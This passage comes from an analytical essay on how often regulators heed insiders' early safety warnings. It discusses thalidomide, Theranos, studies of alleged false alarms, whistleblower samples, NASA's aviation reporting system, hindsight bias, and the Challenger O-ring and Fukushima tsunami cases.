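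Cheung's task was also easier than that of most insiders who warn about new technology. She was reporting a breach of existing rules by a company whose tests were already in use, so CMS did not have to predict anything. Because CMS inspects such laboratories about every two years, her letter may only have sped up a discovery that CMS would have made anyway. That would still have spared some patients an inaccurate test result.

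### The conditions compared

| | Thalidomide | Recombinant DNA | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On the company for sales, but not for trials | No legal rule; scientists accepted limits before anyone had shown harm | On the laboratory to meet federal standards |
| Authority | Strong over sales, weak over trials | Over federally funded research only | Strong |
| Checkable claim | Yes for nerve damage, not yet for birth defects | Hardly | Yes, from the laboratory's own records |
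| Cost of the remedy | Delay to one more sleeping pill | A pause, then secure laboratories | One laboratory stops testing |
| Delivery | A letter in a medical journal | A public appeal by leading scientists, with proposed rules | A letter from a former employee |
| Result | Never approved for sale, but trial supplies harmed some children | Interim rules in 1975 and full guidelines in 1976; feared harms did not appear | Sanctions, after some patients had received unreliable results |

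In all three cases the agency had some authority and the remedy was a fairly small burden, at least for the public. Even in these cases, waiting had a downside. Merrell argued that thalidomide was much safer in an overdose than the barbiturates people were taking instead, and Kelsey conceded there was some truth in this.

The other conditions vary more. Nobody could check the central claim about recombinant DNA, yet the NIH acted within a day of Asilomar. Florence did not address his letter to the FDA. So early action doesn't require all five conditions.

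Legal authority, a warning that can be checked and a fairly cheap remedy do not guarantee that a regulator will act early. The aviation regulator in the DC-10 case and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before Three Mile Island had all three, yet neither used its power in time.

The burden of proof might explain these two failures. Regulators had already approved the door and the reactor, so anyone who wanted a change had to justify reopening the decision, whereas Kelsey only had to keep withholding approval. It is therefore plausible that regulators act earlier on products that are not yet on the market. But Theranos was already selling tests when CMS acted. A defender of the conditional view could reply that CMS inspectors are employed to reopen such questions. That may be true, but the view would then have been adjusted twice to fit awkward cases.

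### Conditions chosen after the fact

Anyone who knows how a story ended can find a condition that was present when officials acted and absent when they did not. Clarke and Eddy's list has about two dozen factors to choose from. Suppose that none of 24 factors has any effect, that they are independent of one another, and that each is present in half of all cases. A researcher studies six cases, three heeded and three missed. The chance that a particular factor is present in all three heeded cases and absent from all three missed ones is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. The chance that at least one of the 24 fits perfectly is

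1 − (63/64)^24 ≈ 0.31

So a researcher would have nearly a one in three chance of finding an explanation that fits every case only by chance. If one of the six cases could be scored either way, as thalidomide can on checkability, the chance rises to 53 percent. Combining factors raises it further. Five yes-or-no conditions can occur in 32 combinations, so in a small set of famous cases nearly every case may have a unique combination.

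The conditions still matter despite this objection. An agency with no power over a product can't ban it, which is clear without a statistical test. But it is doubtful that the conditions predict what an agency will do when it has that power.

A fair test of this view would start with warnings instead of outcomes. A researcher might take every safety complaint an agency received in one year, including false alarms and complaints that everyone has forgotten, and define each condition narrowly before looking at what happened. For instance, a claim might count as checkable if an inspector could have obtained the evidence within a month. People who did not know the outcomes would then score the complaints. If the view is right, officials will have acted in time more often where the conditions held, and the same should be true of a second batch of complaints that was not used to choose the conditions.

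The researcher would also have to separate correct warnings from false ones. If officials respond just as readily to false alarms that meet the conditions, the conditions explain why agencies act but not how well they judge warnings.

Meyer's group has done some of this for foreign policy by separating warnings from signs of trouble. In the theory chapter, they argue for measuring a warning's effect more finely than by whether it led to successful prevention. A regulator could, for example, record how far each complaint got through the six stages from leaving the firm to sufficient action.

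Researchers could also test this view by comparing how quickly the FDA acted on early signs of harm in drug trials before and after the reforms that followed thalidomide. Since then, American companies have had to show the FDA their evidence of safety before testing a drug on people, and report alarming side effects during trials immediately. But thalidomide also made the agency's staff more alert, so faster action after 1962 might be due as much to the memory of the disaster as to the new powers.

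## How often early warnings are heeded

The three views disagree partly about what share of correct early warnings officials act on in time. Nobody knows this share for any large group of warnings. Researchers have counted alleged false alarms and famous whistleblowers and measured the strictness of European and American rules, and some agencies publish how many reports they receive. These figures weaken a few common claims, but none of them gives the share of correct warnings that were heeded in time.

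### How 60 percent can look like zero

After a disaster, investigators search the files, but heeded warnings and false alarms leave few records. This can badly distort the apparent rate at which regulators heed warnings.

Suppose insiders give 100 correct early warnings and officials heed 60 of them. For simplicity, assume that officials prevent a disaster each time they heed a warning, and that the other 40 warnings all end in disaster.

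| | Correct warnings | Disasters | Warnings found by studying disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeded | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share heeded | 60% | | 0% |

A collection of disasters that were preceded by warnings can't show how often officials heed warnings, because it leaves out the cases where they heeded a warning and prevented the disaster. It would contain no heeded warnings whether officials had heeded 5 of every 100 or 95, and adding more disasters would not help. The European Environment Agency's main case histories have the same problem, which is called selection on the outcome.

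Looking for some successes as well helps less than one might expect. If the researcher finds 90 percent of the missed warnings but only 5 percent of the heeded ones, the collection will contain 36 misses and 3 successes, an apparent heeding rate of 8 percent. Anyone who knew those two percentages could correct for them:

true odds of heeding = (3 / 36) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are equivalent to the original 60 percent. But nobody can make the correction, because nobody knows how much easier it is to find a real warning that was missed than one that was heeded.

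The share of correct warnings that regulators heeded would also mean little without the share of false alarms they heeded. An agency that acted on every warning would heed all the correct ones. An agency that heeded 60 percent of both correct and false warnings would do no better than one that chose at random which warnings to heed.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have a reason to publicise false alarms, so these ought to be easier to find than cases where regulators heeded a warning and prevented harm. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases where someone claimed that regulators had overreacted. They found 88 such cases and judged four of them to be real false alarms.

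Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, lists how they classified every case.

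| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence pointed to a real danger | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had considered one danger and overlooked another | Nuclear power |
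| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Removing one danger could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted, and the feared danger was absent | Swine flu in 1976 |

Two of the other three false alarms also date from the 1970s. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected the plant disease that had destroyed much of the 1970 crop to do so again. In 1977 American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to matter in people. The last is the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to approve irradiating food to kill germs.

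Hansen and colleagues' result is easy to misread as a false alarm rate of 4 in 88, or about 5 percent.

The 88 cases are complaints about overreaction, though, not a sample of warnings or regulations. The list also does not show that false alarms are rarer than missed warnings, although Hansen and Tickner conclude that they are. The agency's first volume covered only missed warnings because its editors asked industry representatives for false alarms and received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner also did not test alleged missed warnings as strictly as alleged false alarms.

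The researchers also set the criteria, which favour a low count of false alarms because cases with unclear evidence are not counted as such. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the list. Proof of safety is hard to get, and Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

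Even some of the "real" risks are debatable. A US government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that most forests were not known to be suffering. The risk was therefore real, but if the original warnings predicted much wider damage, they could still count as a false alarm, in the sense that the danger was far smaller than stated. On nuclear power, Hansen and Tickner answer the critics partly by citing its cost, which is a reason not to build a reactor but isn't a danger.

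Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria can label a risk real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. Cox's examples include treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Cox argues that this could explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few are genuine false alarms.

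The study still weakens the argument that a long list of health scares proves regulators overreact. Critics presumably chose examples they found convincing, yet their lists included real hazards such as the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. However, such lists will miss any false alarm that nobody complained about, such as one that led a company to abandon a useful product before the public had heard of it.

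In some of the 11 unregulated alarms, officials were right not to act. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link. Cases like this seldom appear in collections of warnings.

### Starting from the alarm

A fairer sample would include warnings regardless of what happened afterwards. Edward Lawless listed public controversies over technology, and Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked 31 of them, dating from 1948 to 1971, against decades of further evidence. According to a review in *Resources* of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

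That is 58 percent correct, far above the 17 percent in the invented example used earlier to explain base rates. The gap is not surprising, because a warning that becomes a national controversy has usually convinced a number of people already, while an agency also receives complaints that convince nobody. Mazur's figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of the complaints an agency receives are correct, but it is evidence against the idea that prominent warnings are nearly always wrong.

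Mazur also found that alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. The amount of publicity made no difference. Officials therefore have some reason to consider a warning's source, although the source is far from a reliable guide. Rachel Carson, for example, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist, not a research scientist.

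Mazur measured whether warnings were true, not whether officials heeded them, and included warnings from outsiders and warnings that came after harm had begun. A follow-up study could record when officials first acted in each of the same 31 controversies. This would give rough heeding rates for the 18 valid warnings and the 13 false ones, though the sample is very small.

### One hundred risks in Europe and the United States

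Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues came closest to using a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They gathered nearly 12,000 descriptions of risks from 252 sources, merged the duplicates into a list of 2,878 and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers scored a risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equal or impossible to compare.

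Averaged over all 100 risks, the difference between Europe and the United States was close to zero and not statistically significant. The two tied throughout the period on 33 risks, including 12 for which the researchers found no information about rules in either place. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The rest showed either a steady difference or a more complicated pattern.

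This matters for the conditional view, on which regulators should act earlier if the law lets them act before they have proof. The European Union wrote the precautionary principle, which does roughly that, into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Hammitt and his co-authors found a slight shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990, but by 2004 Europe's lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Writing a principle into a treaty may not change much. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that lawmakers had applied the principle inconsistently, partly because nobody had clearly defined how much evidence it requires.

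The sample avoids selection on the outcome, but it still can't be used to calculate how often regulators heed warnings, because Hammitt and colleagues did not try to establish when people first became aware of each risk. If both governments passed the same law, they would score equally whether they had acted within a month of a good warning or ignored it for thirty years. The scores also cover only what the rules said, so strict rules that inspectors hardly enforced, like Britain's 1931 controls on asbestos dust, would score as high as if they had been fully enforced.

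### Thirty whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded dozens of details about each. The cases covered 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders.

Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. Beri and Baker note that studies with fewer famous cases found the same shift towards outside reporting. Regulators therefore often hear about a problem only after the firm has had a chance to deal with it. If a manager fixes the fault, the engineer has no need to write to an agency, so agencies probably see a disproportionate number of disputes that firms refused to settle.

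Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, with the range due to unclear evidence in a few cases. The rate among ordinary whistleblowers could well be lower, since a person who loses a job for speaking up is more likely to become famous. In at least 40 percent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only successful and well-known cases. A heeding rate calculated from it would be near 100 percent, just as the rate from a collection of disasters would be zero, because both sets of cases were selected by outcome. "Successful" is also a loose description, since the sample includes David Lochridge, whose complaint about OceanGate produced no action before Titan imploded.

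Most of the cases also differ from early warnings about technological risks. Only 20 percent involved safety violations, and in 80 percent the wrongdoing was ongoing when the whistleblower reported it. An official who receives evidence of ongoing fraud does not have to judge whether a new technology might cause harm in the future.

### What agencies count

Agencies that receive reports have the data to calculate how often they heed them, but they mostly publish the number received. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people whose information leads to large penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips that fiscal year and awards in 31 enforcement actions. It doesn't give the number of tips the agency investigated or found to be correct.

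Award figures do not measure how often the SEC heeds tips. Dividing 31 by 27,000 gives about one in 870, or about one in 480 without the roughly 12,000 tips that two people sent. But an award requires penalties of more than $1 million and comes only after a case has ended, often long after the tip. Several people may also report the same fraud, and a tip can help without earning anything. In one case the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid no award, because it had not collected any money.

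The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is much closer to what a researcher would want. In October 1974 an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run ASRS as a confidential system.

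ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. When a report describes a hazard that needs correcting, the staff remove the reporter's identity and alert an organisation with authority over the hazard. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports.

The staff do not necessarily ignore the other 279 reports. Many reports do not warn of a wider danger. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, so pilots have a good reason to report their own mistakes. Several reports may also describe the same event.

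The alerts are more like the warnings in question, and response rates are available for some years. ASRS received responses to between 24 and 36 percent of its alerts each year from 1999 to 2006. A response may or may not involve action. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA replied that a controller at Charlotte had given a crew the wrong instructions. An organisation could also fix a hazard without replying.

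NASA describes the number of accidents the system has prevented as "unknowable". It cites changes that drew on the reports, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit. These are probably real successes, but NASA chose the examples, so they cannot show how often an alert leads to a change.

### A record that begins with the warning

To measure how often regulators heed early warnings, researchers would have to start from warnings instead of disasters. They would record each warning when an insider makes it and follow it until the outcome is known. The record would need to include the original wording, because people who know about a disaster tend to remember the warning as clearer than it was. It would also need the official's stated reason for acting or not.

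The ASRS already does some of this. Its staff date-stamp each report on receipt, have two analysts screen it within five working days, and combine reports about the same event. But researchers lack a public record of what happened after each alert. Staff also destroy the original reports to protect the people who sent them, so nobody can ask a reporter years later whether the hazard is still there. A safety register would also have to choose between keeping names for follow-up and destroying them, since people who fear retaliation may not report if their names are kept.

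Judging which warnings were correct would be harder than recording them. Later events will often show whether an unheeded warning was correct, but a heeded one needs separate evidence, such as a laboratory test, because acting on it may have prevented the harm. The people judging the warnings should not know whether officials acted, or they might call every heeded warning correct.

The register would not have to be enormous. If the true heeding rate were about 60 percent, a random sample of 92 correct warnings would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence:

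1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 92

If only 17 percent of warnings were correct, researchers would need to follow about 540 warnings to get the 92 correct ones. They would need several times as many to compare agencies or test the conditions that supposedly favour early action.

An agency's register would still miss warnings that never left the firm. Including those would require companies to log internal safety reports under the same rules and let outside researchers see them. The length of follow-up would also have to suit the hazard. A few years might be enough for a faulty aircraft door, but many people who breathed asbestos dust did not fall ill for decades.

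## Whether the danger could have been recognised at the time

Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge whether a competent official could have checked a warning when it arrived.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments that measured hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read a false outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

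Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all 24, students who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it more likely than the students who didn't know the result did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An investigator who sorts through an agency's memos after a disaster also has to judge which facts were relevant while knowing the result.

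In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. This barely helped, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the error was 8.7 points. That task is the closest to an inquiry's, which is to work out what an official could have seen.

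Later results are mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online replication record, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's estimates averaged about 61 percent in hindsight and 50 percent in foresight, but people who first gave a hindsight estimate could lower it when then asked for a foresight one. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards the actual outcome, yet they rated that outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. The bias is therefore a serious risk, but a reviewer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

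Engineers can also reasonably learn from an outcome. If a seal fails on a cold day, they should worry more about cold. But they would be wrong to assume that anyone should have been equally worried before it failed.

### How to reconstruct a case

A reviewer can limit the bias by working through a case in a fixed order:

1. Start with documents written before the harm, and use later testimony only to fill gaps. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had happened. An honest witness at an inquiry can make the same mistake.
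2. List what each official had received by each date.
3. Collect the reassuring evidence as well, along with the other warnings and the other explanations that people were considering.
4. Write down exactly what the warning predicted, including when it would happen and how likely it was.
5. Ask what a competent reader could have checked, and how long that would have taken.

### The night before the Challenger launch

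The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after ignition, killing all seven people on board. The case is useful here because engineers and managers argued about the danger the evening before, and many of the documents survive. It is not evidence of how regulators treat warnings, because NASA was the shuttle's operator, not a regulator.

Two booster rockets made by the contractor Morton Thiokol helped lift the shuttle. Thiokol shipped each rocket in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If the primary ring did not seal quickly enough after ignition, hot gas could blow past it and reach the secondary ring, the backup. Challenger exploded because gas burned through one of these joints.

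Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, traced the engineers' concern about cold to a launch in January 1985. After days of exceptional cold, the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson then compressed an O-ring between two metal plates and moved the plates slightly apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

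That July, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that people would die if the joints between the segments leaked as another type of joint had. Thiokol briefed NASA on the seals in August, and NASA decided to keep flying while engineers redesigned the joint. In September, Boisjoly listed data that might reveal the cause of the leaks, including the air temperature at each launch, but the engineers received none of it.

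On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was 26 to 29°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's teleconference from documents and testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rings would be harder and slower to seal, perhaps so slow that the backup would not work either. When asked to quantify this, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

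George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation to delay the launch, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, later testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, it had instead tried to prove the rocket would not work, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait.

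The engineers' warning was less definite than it seems in retrospect. They predicted that colder rings would seal more slowly, and objected to flying so far outside their experience, but they did not predict that Challenger would explode or give a probability. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held.

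Some of the reassuring evidence was also quite good. Thiokol had fired four rockets on the ground with the rings at 47 to 50°F, and none had leaked. Robison and his co-authors argue that these tests were harder on the joints than a real flight. Other tests had shown that a ring could still seal with a piece an eighth of an inch deep cut out of it. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had survived. The joint problems also had possible causes other than cold. The putty that protected the rings had changed, and NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which the engineers expected to push some primary rings out of position.

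NASA's managers did not all have the same information. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, heard the engineers' warning in full at the teleconference. Reinartz told Marshall's director about Thiokol's concerns that evening, but decided not to tell the managers of the whole shuttle programme. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme, and Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the launch, never learned that the engineers had objected, so they could not have checked the warning. They also did not know that Mulloy had waived a launch restriction over the seals six times in a row.

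### What the flight records showed

Thiokol faxed NASA 13 charts to support its recommendation. *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (Tufte, 1997) points out that the charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. They also left out the flights without damage. This was selection on the outcome, so the charts could not show whether damage was more common in the cold.

The table shows how much the answer depends on which flights are included. It uses Simonoff's (1999) list of damaged rings in the joints between rocket segments, which covers only 23 flights because one flight's rockets sank. A correlation of zero means no linear relationship between temperature and damage, and a negative one means more damage at lower temperatures.

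| Flights included | What they suggest about temperature |
|---|---|
| The two with temperatures in Thiokol's charts | Gas got past a ring at both 53°F and 75°F |
| The seven with damage | Almost no relationship (correlation +0.02) |
| All 23 with known damage | More damage in the cold (correlation −0.51) |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

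(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This slightly exaggerates the evidence, because it is easier to choose a dividing line at 65°F after seeing the data.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk NASA had taken by applying logistic regression to the records of the 23 flights. This method estimates how the probability of an event changes with another variable, in this case temperature. At 31°F, the temperature when Challenger launched, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. Even a warm launch was fairly dangerous, which supports the engineers' private view that the shuttle should not have been flying until the joints were fixed.

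A similar calculation shows where such a figure comes from. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a review of how NASA assessed risks, estimated the probability *p* that hot gas would erode the primary ring in a given joint at temperature *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

At 31°F this gives *p* = 0.95. On earlier flights, gas had got past about 29 percent of the eroded primary rings, and had eroded the secondary ring in about 29 percent of those cases. Multiplying the three figures gives a probability of about 8 percent that gas would erode the secondary ring in any one joint.

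The last step was largely guesswork, because no secondary ring had ever failed. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer called the outcome of such a leak a "jump ball". If that means a one in two chance that the secondary ring would fail, the committee's method gives a 2 to 22 percent probability that at least one of the six joints would fail.

The range is wide partly because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The committee also described its calculation as only an illustration. But it did test one of the rival explanations, and found that the pressure used in the leak checks had no statistically significant effect on erosion in these joints after allowing for temperature.

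With an estimated 13 percent chance of disaster, Challenger would probably have survived the launch, but the risk to the seven people aboard was far too high to accept when officials could have waited for warmer weather. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Presidential Commission's conclusion as a failure to prevent a "predictable accident", which is too strong if it means that officials should have expected an explosion.

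These estimates also benefit a little from hindsight. The statisticians used only data from flights before the accident, but they knew that a joint had failed in the cold. That led them to examine joints and temperature, while an analyst in January 1986 might have started with the putty.

An account reposted on the technology site Slashdot describes a business-school exercise that disguises the case as a decision about a motor race. Students see the temperatures of the races in which an engine failed and decide whether to race on an unusually cold day. According to this account, almost everyone chooses to race, and hardly any students ask about the races without a failure. The exercise suggests that intelligent people can easily miss a check that seems obvious afterwards, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

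### Who was to blame for the charts

A plot of the seven damaged flights has also caused confusion about what happened in the teleconference. Dalal and his co-authors wrote in their introduction that the plot played an important part in the discussion, and Cherry's *Challenger* reprinted that introduction for statistics students. According to Tufte, two members of the commission's staff drew the plot after the accident to illustrate the poor reasoning beforehand. It is not among the 13 charts that Thiokol sent.

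The mistake persists in *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, which still describes the engineers presenting the plot that night. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012) similarly treats some charts decorated with little rockets as part of NASA's discussions before the launch, although Tufte had explained that they were made for the later inquiry. Readers who believe either account will overestimate how much of the evidence the people on the call had in front of them, which is a good reason to begin with dated documents.

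Tufte blamed the engineers who made the 13 charts. He thought they had the right theory but had failed to show the evidence for it, and he criticised them for basing their 53°F limit on one flight. He plotted damage against temperature for every flight, extended the scale to 29°F to show how much colder this launch was than earlier ones, and argued that with such a chart "no one would have dared" to launch.

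Robison and his co-authors replied that Tufte had misread what the engineers knew and what they were arguing. The engineers could not have drawn his chart, because they had temperatures for only two flights, although Boisjoly had requested the data. They were also more worried about whether the O-rings would seal at all than about how badly gas had eroded them. They were arguing that NASA should not fly so far outside its experience when nobody understood the leaks, rather than trying to prove a correlation.

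Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply to Tufte is convincing about what information the engineers had that night. Robison and his co-authors are less convincing when they accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, because the committee that reviewed NASA's risk assessments lists the same figures as joint temperatures.

Tufte was right that the charts were unpersuasive. They made it easy for managers to see the flights at 53°F and 75°F as similar, although the colder one had much more black grease behind its rings. Boisjoly explained this difference on the call, but a chart of all the flights would have made it harder to dismiss the role of cold. Even the reply concedes that the engineers could have presented their case better.

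But Tufte had little basis for being so sure that a better chart would have stopped the launch. Hardy and Mulloy might have said that the sample was small, or pointed to the successful ground tests. Tufte already knew the outcome when he drew his chart, and it is easy to overestimate how convincing the chart would have been to someone who did not.

### What a competent official could have checked

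On the night before the launch, a competent NASA manager could have asked how many cold flights had returned without damage. Finding the answer might have taken longer than the few hours available. Launch staff could supply that day's temperatures over the phone, but someone would have had to find the figures for 24 earlier launches and estimate how cold the O-rings had been. Being unable to get an answer in time would have been a good reason to postpone the launch.

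Officials who knew about the problem in the summer of 1985 had months before the launch to check the danger from cold. By then they knew about the leak at 53°F, and Thompson had already shown that cold rings were slow to recover their shape. They could have sorted the flights by temperature and counted the damaged ones without advanced statistics. But the case became stronger as more flights returned, and the last of the four cold flights with damage took place only 16 days before the accident.

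Reinartz and Mulloy had reason enough to take Thiokol's warning seriously on the night of 27 January. According to Tufte, it was the company's only recommendation against a launch in 12 years. It is harder to say whether an official should have picked out a warning that was one of many.

In 1985, the O-rings were one item on NASA's list of parts whose failure could be critical. To judge whether officials should have dealt with the rings first, a researcher would have to assess the rest of that list as it stood then, without knowing which part would fail. NASA had no reliable way of doing this. Even the method it proposed in 1987 graded dangers with words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and a review committee found that the method could not always determine which of two potentially fatal faults was more urgent.

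## Whether heeding the warning would have prevented the harm

NASA could have made the Challenger launch much safer by waiting for warmer weather. Few other cases have such a simple alternative. Officials who receive a warning can usually respond in several ways, some of which would do nothing to prevent the harm.

A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened if a regulator had acted differently. Anyone who blames an official for a disaster relies on one, often without stating it. So does anyone who applies the decision rule *p* × *L* > *C*, because *L* is an estimate of the avoidable loss.

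### What a counterfactual needs

A counterfactual should start from a specific action that the regulator had the legal power to take on a specific date. "Taking the warning seriously" is too vague, because nobody can work out what would have followed from it. The counterfactual should then trace how the action would have stopped the harm, allowing for how long it would have taken, who might have evaded it and what new harm it might have caused.

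If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had made the DC-10 door repairs compulsory in July 1972, the order would probably have helped, but it might not have saved the 346 people killed in the crash near Paris. The aircraft that crashed had not yet left the factory at that time. But the company's inspectors signed off a repair to it that nobody had made, and they might have done the same under a binding order. An order would, however, have given the FAA a reason to check.

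Sometimes nobody can say what the regulator would have done. The board that investigated OceanGate concluded only that early intervention "may have" changed the company's plans.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. Four of the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the original design allowed for a tsunami of just over 3 metres.

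In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts published a warning that a type of earthquake that produces unusually large tsunamis could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off eastern Japan, including the waters off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere in that area at about 20 percent within 30 years. Within weeks the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO about the warning. TEPCO replied that no such earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history, and later said it would handle the question with probability methods. The agency accepted this.

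TEPCO did not have the wave calculated until 2008, when an affiliated company estimated that it could reach 15.7 metres on the south-east side of the site. TEPCO looked into defences, then decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the committee's assessment first. Meanwhile, researchers were examining traces the tsunami of 869 had left in the ground along the coast to the north.

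On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency power equipment, which was on the ground floors and in the basements. Three reactors lost cooling, their fuel was badly damaged and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

About 3,700 residents sued, according to Associated Press' *Japan top court*. They argued that the industry minister should have used a legal power to make TEPCO protect the plant. The minister could order an operator to alter or stop using a plant that did not meet technical standards. In June 2022, in the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021 (Ju) 342*, three of the four judges ruled for the government.

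The majority reasoned that an order would probably have led TEPCO to build a sea wall, because the usual way to protect a Japanese reactor was to keep water off the site. TEPCO would have designed the wall for the wave in the 2008 estimate, which the judges considered reasonable and cautious, but the actual tsunami was very different from that estimate.
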